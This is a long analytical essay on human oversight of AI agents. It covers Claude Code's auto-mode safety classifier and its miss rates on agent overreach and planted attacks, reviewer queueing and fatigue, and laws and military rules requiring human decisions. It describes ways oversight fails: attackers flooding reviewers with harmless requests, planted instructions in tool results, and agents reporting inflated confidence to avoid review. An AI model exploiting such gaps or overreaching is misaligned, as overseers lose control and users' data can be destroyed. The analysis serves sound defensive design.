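Suppose the engineer runs her cleanup in auto mode, and the agent starts by searching for old files. Tools that only read or search can't change anything, so they are on a fixed allow-list and run at once. Actions that match the user's standing permissions also run at once, but auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent do almost anything. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about 43 per cent of active command-line users had given blanket permission for a programming language such as Python, and another 5 per cent had permitted every command. If auto mode honoured these permissions,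 the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier, and the check would fail Anderson's requirement that it always run. Anthropic concedes that its list of permissions to ignore will inevitably be incomplete.

Next, the agent writes a cleanup script in the project folder. Auto mode allows edits there without running the classifier, because the user can review them through version control.

The agent then tries to run the script, which would delete the database. The classifier checks commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It is instructed to judge what the script would do, even if the command that starts it looks harmless. The classifier can see the earlier call in which the agent wrote the script, which a one-line approval prompt would not show the engineer. It would presumably have less to go on if somebody else had written the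 script, because it doesn't see the contents of files that the agent reads.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter finds no problem, the command runs. Otherwise, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most commands pass the filter, so the second stage, which is slower and uses more compute, runs only occasionally.

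Both stages see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the tool results, which could mislead them. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. With the tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

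If the reasoning stage also blocks the action, the engineer sees no prompt. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. It might then list the databases it classifies as old and ask the engineer which to delete. Auto mode returns to manual approval once refusals reach a limit. If that happens when no one is available to approve actions, the software ends the process, so auto mode fails closed in that case.

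Two further checks address ways the classifier could be misled. A separate scan looks for planted instructions in web pages and other tool results, and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The other check applies when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its task as a user message, so anything the first agent told it to do would look authorised. The classifier therefore examines the task at handover, while it can still compare it with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the work comes back, but can then only issue a warning.

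### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the auto mode classifier in March 2026. The classifier stopped 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The filter alone would have missed fewer of the overreach cases, at 6.6 per cent, but blocked far more harmless actions, at 8.5 per cent. The reasoning stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, and it releases most of the harmless ones along with some of the dangerous ones.

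To see what this exchange amounts to, imagine 10,000 actions of which 10 are dangerous, and apply the rates for overreach.

| | Dangerous actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 9 | About 850 |
| Both stages | About 8 | About 40 |

The reasoning stage prevents about 810 needless refusals but lets roughly one more dangerous action through. Of the 48 actions that the full classifier stops, 40 are harmless. An engineer would find it tiresome to answer 48 requests, but in auto mode a wrong refusal usually means only that the agent has to make one more attempt. The two dangerous actions that get through are a more serious problem, because just one of them, such as deleting the production database, could do enough damage to outweigh the benefit of stopping the other eight.

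The example is only a rough guide because it combines rates that Anthropic measured on different sets of actions. The false-block rate comes from ordinary work, while the miss rate comes from cases that Anthropic selected because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. That sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on it. With only 52 cases, about nine misses would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between roughly 9 and 30 per cent. The proportion of dangerous actions, one in a thousand, is invented for the example.

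Whether a miss rate of 17 per cent is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The size of each group therefore matters. Anthropic's August count found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

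### Changes since the launch

Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the state of the system. Before the agent runs a command that could discard work in a code project, the classifier now receives the changes that the user has not yet saved to the project's history. Before the agent uploads code, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These additions bring the classifier closer to Reddy and colleagues' rules, which read the database before allowing a change.

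The company also introduced "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier is supposed never to approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The check is still not deterministic, because the classifier has to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories.

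Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a subset of those attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. A programmer who corrects a deterministic rule can work out which decisions will change, but a company that changes a classifier has to test it again to find out which attacks it no longer catches.

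Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Users who had fixed a different setting kept it, and auto mode remained optional for large organisations. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week, and that administrators of large organisations would be notified before the same change applied to them. The evidence in the August announcement comes only from Claude Code, so it does not establish how often the classifier will be wrong about an agent that handles somebody's email or documents, where there may be no version control to undo a mistake.

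## The case for sending only some actions to a person

Claude Code's auto mode makes nearly all decisions without the user and involves her only when refusals accumulate. A company could instead plan which actions a person will see. For example, built-in checks would let the agent read old files and block any change to its own permissions, while an engineer would decide on the few deletions that fall between those cases. Supporters of this arrangement accept both that an engineer has knowledge a check lacks and that nobody can read every request.

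Kaptein and colleagues describe human approval as a step that a governance mechanism can invoke, not as a mechanism in its own right. They consider the mechanism to be the policy behind the request, which also determines what the agent may do once a person approves. They think a person who has seen an agent's history can exercise judgment that no written policy can copy, but they find three weaknesses in approval that has no policy behind it. A large group of agents produces more requests than people can read. An agent may already have broken a rule before it asks for approval, for instance by opening confidential records that it then asks to email. And an attacker can lead an agent to the point of approval through steps that each look harmless. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested it in an experiment.

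### How many requests a team can review

The first weakness is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a company's agents make A tool calls an hour and its software escalates a share r of them. The company has k reviewers, who can each handle m requests an hour. They can keep up only if

A × r < k × m

If requests arrive faster than people can answer them, a backlog grows. The backlog tends to grow even if the two rates are equal on average, because reviewers can't use quiet periods to answer requests that haven't arrived yet.

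Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 calls an hour, or 1,000 calls altogether. If the software sends 10 per cent of them to a person and each review takes two minutes, 100 requests arrive every hour and one reviewer can answer 30. The company therefore needs at least four reviewers, who would be busy 83 per cent of the time. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and widely varying review times), a request would wait about two minutes on average before anyone opened it. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to less than half a minute.

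If the company grows to 500 agents and changes nothing else, it needs at least 34 reviewers. If it keeps four reviewers, it has to either escalate less than 1.2 per cent of calls instead of 10 per cent, or cut each review from two minutes to about 14 seconds.

Suppose the company does none of these things. If the agents stop work while they wait for approval, the backlog is limited because waiting agents make no new requests, but they sit idle. Four reviewers can answer 120 requests an hour. With one request for every ten calls, that allows about 1,200 calls an hour, instead of the 10,000 that 500 agents would otherwise make. If the agents carry on with other work while they wait, the backlog grows by 880 requests an hour. Either way, the company has a strong reason to want faster approvals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for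 the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents interact.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same condition to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI tools let people submit more and longer documents. If the work of reviewing grows by a fixed percentage each year while the institution adds the same number of reviewers each year, the work eventually exceeds what they can do, however much spare capacity they started with. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling a staff that otherwise stays the same size delays that point by only 2.6 years. Naito also cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

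Naito describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions that can't control how much work arrives. But a company controls how many agents it runs. It could stop adding agents once its reviewers are fully occupied, although it would then give up some of the savings it bought the agents for.

### When a review is worth its cost

A company that can't review everything needs a rule for choosing. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, q the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and c the cost of one review. If the software lets the action run, the expected loss is p × H. If it asks first, the company pays c and still loses (1 − q) × p × H on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. Asking is therefore cheaper when

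p × H × q > c

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, takes two minutes per review, and catches 80 per cent of harmful actions. Each review then costs $2. If losing the production database would cost $100,000, reviewing a deletion pays for itself whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 in 40,000. For an old report that would cost $50 to recreate, the chance has to be above 5 per cent. The company should send a deletion to the reviewer if the target could be the production database, even when the deletion is almost certainly fine, and let the agent delete old reports even when it is somewhat unsure about them.

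Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) counts both kinds of mistake. In the paper, the cost of sending a case to a person is the price of the review plus the person's error rate times the cost of the error. The paper also calculates the highest price at which a review still saves money, by dividing the expected savings from fewer errors by the share of cases sent to a person. That calculation assumes the reviewer is always right, so a company with reviewers who make mistakes should set a lower limit.

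The software can also refuse an action without asking anyone. This is better than a review if the action is very probably harmful, or if the agent can easily do without it. People then only need to review cases where the action might be harmful and the company would lose something by refusing it.

The rule depends on an estimate of p, which can be badly wrong for rare events. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, a method that returns every answer it cannot rule out, with a guarantee that the right one will be included in, say, 90 per cent of cases. They used 15 datasets from fields such as fraud detection and medicine, in which the harmful cases were less common. The guarantee held overall for the standard method, but on the most unbalanced data it included the right answer for fewer than 1 per cent of the rare cases. It could reach 90 per cent by doing well on the common, harmless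 ones. When they applied the guarantee separately to each kind of case, the figure for rare cases rose by 61.7 percentage points on average.

An agent's dangerous actions are rare, so software that sorts actions could score very well overall and still let most of the dangerous ones through. A company should measure the software's performance on dangerous actions alone. Stricter sorting will presumably send reviewers more actions for which the software can't rule out harm.

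### What a tired reviewer does to the rule

If the reviewer is tired and catches 20 per cent of harmful actions instead of 80, each review prevents a quarter as much harm. An action then has to be four times as likely to cause harm before a review is worth $2. The threshold rises to 1 in 10,000 for the database and to 20 per cent for the old report.

Fatigue also raises the cost of asking for approval, because each request leaves the reviewer less attention for later ones. Suppose one more request lowers her chance of catching harm by two percentage points on each of the next 20 requests, each with an expected loss of $100. The extra request then costs $40 in missed harm, plus $2 for her time. If the action under review has an expected loss of $10 and the review prevents 80 per cent of it, the review saves $8, which is more than the $2 for her time but less than the full cost of $42.

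Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions of the kind coding agents take, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. A set of rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the software sent every action that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, its capacity. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20 per cent. The table shows the results for three capacities.

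| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions escalated at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with capacity for 25 reviews catches only one dangerous action in five by the 65th request. If the software escalates all 125 actions, almost half reach the reviewer after that point. Escalating only 64 per cent lets some dangerous actions through unseen, but it spares the reviewer 45 requests, and in the simulation the reviewer catches more dangerous actions overall.

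Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and no person reviewed any actions. If a reviewer gets worse with every request and the software can identify some of the harmless ones, it is unsurprising that the best setting sends only some actions to the reviewer. Attention probably does decline when people approve many harmless requests, but Turan knows of no measured curve for people who review agents. The percentages in the table can't serve as forecasts either, because Turan labeled two thirds of the test actions dangerous, a far higher share than an agent would ordinarily produce, and real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh.

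The simulation also doesn't show that escalating less is the best remedy. If the reviewer could handle 125 requests before tiring, escalating everything would let nothing through, so the same model supports shorter shifts and more reviewers just as well.

Turan also used the model to study an attack in which the attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones, hoping to tire the reviewer before the malicious one arrives. If the software escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. If it escalates 26 per cent, the attack fails until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions, and by about 250 the lower rate protects no better than the higher one. Escalating less therefore forces the attacker to send more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

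### How the reviewer's accuracy sets the amount of review

The share of cases a company has to send to a person to reach a given accuracy also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If a is the agent's accuracy, h the reviewer's and T the target for all cases combined, that share is (T − a) / (h − a). For an agent that is right in 80 per cent of the cases it decides alone and a target of 85 per cent, the share is 0.05 / (h − 0.80).

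| Reviewer's accuracy | Share of cases that need review |
|---|---|
| 95% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 87% | 71% |
| 85% | 100% |
| Below 85% | No amount is enough |

If the reviewer's accuracy falls from 95 to 87 per cent, the work more than doubles. This calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because when software keeps only the agent's surest answers, those answers are more accurate than the full set.

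*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version, run with 16 agent systems and 750 medical audit cases. In each case, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. The software accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

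Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of the reviewed cases would come out right, but no clinician reviewed them. The agents' accepted answers were right less than 90 per cent of the time at every threshold, so no mixture of agents and reviewers could exceed 90 per cent. With a target of 85 per cent, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to a person. This was partly because of a safety margin, which required the threshold to beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases and so to reach 90 per cent, the highest accuracy possible.

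The systems differed widely at a target of 76 per cent. The table lists four of them, and its last column shows how accurate the reviewers must be for the arrangement to meet the target with statistical confidence.

| System | Agent's accuracy alone | Share of cases sent to a person | Lowest reviewer accuracy that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
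| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are about equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its stated confidence predicts its mistakes less well. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the company would miss its target if the clinicians were right 88 per cent of the time rather than the 90 per cent assumed.

The assumption may well be generous. It holds the clinician's accuracy constant across cases, although Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the cases software sends to a person may be harder than average. It also leaves out fatigue. If accuracy falls as reviews increase, a company that responds to a missed target by sending more cases to the same clinicians could move further from it. The method also counts every error equally, which may be acceptable for a medical audit but not for an agent that can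 delete a database. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe losses but did not apply one in this test.

### Tiers, caps and planted errors

Companies that send only some actions to a person usually sort actions into tiers. OpenAI gave Operator, its web-browsing agent, three tiers. The user confirms actions that have real-world consequences and watches the agent while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, lets a person either approve a proposed action or take back control and change its details or add missing information before it runs.

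OpenAI's tiers depend mainly on how much harm an action could do, and Amazon's on how much the person can contribute. In the engineer's case, a company might let the agent delete any database on a list of disposable ones, require it to ask her about databases that aren't on any list, and block it from deleting a production database that has no verified backup. She would then be asked only about deletions where her knowledge makes a difference.

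A company can also cap the number of requests that reach a reviewer. Naito proposes such a cap for institutions and measures the load by features that software can count, such as the length of a patent application and the number of its claims. For agents, a company could count the files a command changes or the lines in a script, since one long script may take longer to review than ten simple deletions.

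The company then has to decide what happens to requests above the cap. The cap protects the reviewer's attention whatever the company chooses, but if the software lets the extra requests run, an attacker who floods the reviewer with harmless requests can get a malicious one through to the database without review. If the software holds or refuses them, which is called failing closed, the flood only delays work.

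The escalation rule and the calculations above all need a figure for how often reviewers catch harm. A company can estimate this by having the software occasionally show the reviewer a dangerous request that it has made up and will not carry out, and record whether she refuses it. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted requests, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent. Chatrath and colleagues advise using the low end of the plausible range when deciding whether an arrangement meets its target. Planted requests also take up some of the reviewer's attention, and if they are much more frequent or more obvious than real dangers, the test will overstate how often she catches real ones.

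Approving whole plans reduces the number of requests more sharply. If each of the 50 agents starts a new task every two hours, the company has 25 plans an hour to review. At five minutes per plan, this would take about two reviewers, compared with more than three for single actions. Claude Code's users also reject plans much more often than single actions, which suggests that people consider plans more carefully.

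However, an agent often learns what it needs to do only after it starts. The engineer learns little from a plan to "delete unused databases" if the agent hasn't yet looked for them. It would be better to let the agent search first and then submit a plan that names each database to be deleted. A built-in check should compare every later call with the approved plan and escalate any call that departs from it. Without that check, her approval would bind the agent no more than an instruction in its prompt.

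### Who decides what a person sees

Critics of the mixed arrangement can object that whoever sets the tiers makes the real decision. If 50 agents make 1,000 calls an hour and the software escalates 10 per cent of them, no person sees the other 900. If the software escalates 70 per cent of dangerous actions and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those, together they stop 63 per cent. Even a perfect reviewer could stop only 70 per cent, because she never sees the rest. Kaptein and colleagues would probably accept this as a description of the arrangement, since they also think governance happens in the policy that determines when a person is asked.

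Reasonable people also differ on which tier an action belongs in. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe to run without approval, and the pragmatic one 87. A change in attitude to risk, with no change in the facts, can therefore nearly double the number of actions that run without approval. The experiment can't establish how much real reviewers disagree, because Turan chose the three temperaments.

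Someone also has to choose how heavily the escalation rule weighs a missed dangerous action against an unnecessary request. Turan treated a missed action of the most dangerous kind as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary request. With that ratio, and before allowing for fatigue, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that a smaller ratio would give a different answer. A company that pays its reviewers but doesn't bear its customers' losses has a reason to choose a smaller ratio. Its reviewers may then take the blame for a workload they did not set.

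In some designs, the agent influences whether a person checks its work. Chatrath and colleagues send cases to a clinician according to the agent's stated confidence, but the Gemini models they tested reported 100 per cent confidence in up to 73 per cent of cases. Under such a system, an agent that reported high confidence that the production database was an old copy would avoid review. For dangerous actions, the software should decide whether to involve a person based at least partly on facts the agent can't influence, such as the database's recent activity.

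Defenders of the mixed arrangement can reply that people also set the tiers, and that they have more time and better information for this than a reviewer has for a single request. They can discuss a rule, test it on past actions and change it after a mistake. This is a fair answer as long as somebody checks the actions that the rules let through. The company could send a reviewer a random 1 per cent of the actions that its software allowed, which is nine an hour in the example. The reviewer would soon notice a common error in the tiers, but would see only about one in a hundred of the dangerous actions that the software allowed, and only after they had run.

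## The case for requiring a person because the decision must be human

In the calculations behind a mix of human approval and built-in checks, a reviewer is a detector with a cost per use and a chance of catching harm. By that reasoning, software should replace the reviewer if it catches more harm for less money. Some laws, military rules and security procedures forbid this. Their defenders see the person as the safeguard and would not accept a more accurate machine instead.

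People who want a human to make the decision have different reasons. Some believe that anyone who stands to lose a job, a loan or their life has a claim to a decision by another human being. Others think that no single actor should control a very dangerous power. Security engineers have a narrower reason. They want a hand on a physical device because it proves that software running elsewhere did not complete the action alone. An arrangement can satisfy one of these concerns without addressing the others. If an engineer taps a button to let her agent delete customer records, the tap shows that somebody was at her desk, but the customers had no chance to be heard and she still held the power alone.

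### A decision owed to the person it affects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as by refusing them a loan. The right doesn't depend on whether the decision was correct, so a bank can't avoid it by showing that its software predicts defaults better than its staff.

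A company may nonetheless automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In those cases, a human makes a decision only after the automated one, and only for people who ask.

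Having people review decisions only on request takes much less work than having them review every decision. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every application would take about 21 people working eight hours each. If the software decides and 5 per cent of applicants ask for a person, the reviews take a little over eight hours. Part of the time saved comes from applicants who don't know they have the right to ask or don't expect it to help them.

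Companies could also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the decision, with one firm's software producing a score and another firm's employee signing the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would lose her protection, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score. By the same logic, an AI agent that ranks employees for dismissal may have made the decision even if a manager sends the letters.

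At the end of August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and would require human review, notice and data access when they rely primarily on such systems. A person would have to review and corroborate the system's conclusion, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours*. As of 3 September, Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign the bill. He vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared the concerns of the bill's author but found the rules overly broad.

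Supporters of SB 947 argue for it on grounds other than error rates. In a press release from the California State Senate, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labour federation that sponsored the bill, appealed to "the dignity of work".

The EU's AI Act combines the concern that a person should make the decision with the concern about mistakes. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and much of the article would be unnecessary if the software made no serious mistakes.

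Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Separate verification lets fewer false matches through. If each verifier would accept one false match in five and they judge independently, both will accept only one in 25. If the second sees the first's answer and defers to it, they will still accept close to one in five.

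In 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that build agents may face legal pressure sooner. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime can already steer these companies towards designs that people can oversee.

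Whether anyone really has a claim to a human decision is harder to settle than what the laws require. Defenders often point to what a person can do that software can't, which is partly an argument about accuracy. For example, a manager who meets an employee with six unexplained absences may learn that her father was dying and decide to overlook them. Software that lacks this fact may reach a bad result, but a better system could collect it.

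Suppose that a company's software wrongly dismisses 100 people in every 10,000 cases, and its managers, after hearing everyone out, wrongly dismiss 300. If a rule requires managers to decide, 200 more people wrongly lose their jobs. Anyone who defends the rule on grounds of dignity has to believe that the hearing justifies those extra dismissals. They could reply that managers should use the software's advice, which might recover some of the lost accuracy, or that employees should be able to choose whether a manager or the software decides. The GDPR's exception for consent takes the second approach, which makes sense if the claim to a human decision belongs to the affected person, who can then give it up.

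The case for requiring a person seems strongest when the decision is about what to forgive or how much to demand of somebody, since there may be no correct answer for software to predict. It is weak when only the physical outcome matters. For example, passengers are not demeaned when positive train control brakes a train without human approval.

### Machines that use force

Someone killed by a weapon can't ask a person to review the decision, as a refused borrower can, so any human decision has to come before the attack. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that because machines lack morality and mortality, they should not have the power of life and death over people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines free of fear and anger might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Both could be right,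 because Heyns's objection would apply however well the machines behaved.

News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that directly target humans, with restrictions on the rest. Better engineering could in principle make a weapon predictable enough to escape the first ban, but a weapon that directly targets humans would remain forbidden however well it worked.

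*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials who revised the directive in 2023 wrote in War on the Rocks that it neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for each tactical use of force. A commander can exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to release a weapon that will then find its own targets.

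The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which resembles a human gate. An operator-supervised weapon can act alone while somebody watches and can stop it, which is human intervention. An autonomous weapon, once activated, needs neither a gate nor intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows how easily a semi-autonomous weapon can become an autonomous one. In its example, an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets.

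Just Security also notes that some weapons could operate fully autonomously, and that the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require it. The crew of such a weapon makes the decision because it is ordered to, and new orders could remove that step without any change to the machine.

Military requirements for human approval may be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop" and future systems as ones in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. People could then intervene in an action but would no longer have to approve it first. The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop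 for critical operational decisions.

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires a review every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary what would protect troops and civilians if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that the Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command that is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, but does not mention a revised directive.

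Congress may write the existing standard into law. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

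The latest round of international talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding rule. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to turn those elements into a treaty. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

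The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia actively obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying reporting by The Guardian. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Requiring human control over conventional weapons therefore has wide support, but for now the requirement depends on each country's own policy and on the general laws of war.

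### Powers that nobody should hold alone

Another worry is that somebody with access to a nuclear weapon might use it without authority. American forces have long applied two-person control, which requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. If one officer in 1,000 would misuse a weapon and the two act independently, the chance that both would is one in a million. The protection is much weaker if they plot together or if one follows the other.

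Machinery enforces the rule that two people must act together. In the classic launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers each had a key, and they had to turn their keys at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. An officer willing to ignore the written rule therefore could not turn both keys alone. Ordinarily, two officers in a second launch centre also had to turn their keys.

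A permissive action link divides the power in another way. It is a coded lock inside the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. People without access to the weapon hold the code, and the crew receives it only with an authenticated order. Later versions disable themselves after too many wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered such locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies, where a few guards might otherwise have been the only barrier between a foreign crew and a nuclear bomb.

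Britain chose to rely more on trust. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs, the last of which was retired in 1998, never had coded locks, and that a crew could arm them with a key like those used for bicycle locks.

A lock's protection also depends on the people who manage its codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros because commanders feared that a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the lock worked as designed but did nothing to prevent an unauthorized launch.

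Two-person control also doesn't apply to the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The officers below check whether the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Two-person control guards against a rogue crew far better than against a rogue president, although a president still depends on other people to carry out the order, and they could refuse one that was plainly illegal.

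Dividing the power among machines doesn't work if one person can reconfigure them all. For example, if a company requires three programs to agree before anything deletes the production database, an administrator who can reconfigure all three still holds the power alone. The best reason to prefer separate people is that she can't reconfigure them in this way. Software controlled by organisations with different interests could give the same protection, so the argument supports independent control, and people are the most familiar way to get it.

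Governments have said that they want people to make decisions about using nuclear weapons in any case. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it is not a treaty and includes no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so either country could let AI interpret radar data or recommend targets, and a leader with ten minutes to respond might have little other information. The Senate's draft defence bill would go further by forbidding the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

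### Proof that somebody was there

An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop can read her passwords and click any button on her screen, including "approve". A security key is meant to stop the attacker from approving actions without her. It is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that holds a secret number and has a touch sensor connected to the key's own chip.

When a server needs approval, it sends a random challenge. The browser adds the site's address and passes the request to the key. The key's chip waits until somebody touches the sensor, then uses its secret number to sign the request and a mark recording the touch. The server refuses the action if the signature is invalid or the mark is missing. Software on the laptop can request a signature but can't produce one, because the secret number never leaves the key. If nobody touches the sensor, the request expires and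 the action doesn't go ahead.

The technical standard for these keys calls this a test of user presence. It distinguishes this from user verification, in which the person also enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. A touch shows only that something pressed the sensor. In 2020 the engineer Bertrand Fan described a small motorised finger he had built to press his key on command, which passed the test even when he was nowhere near the key.

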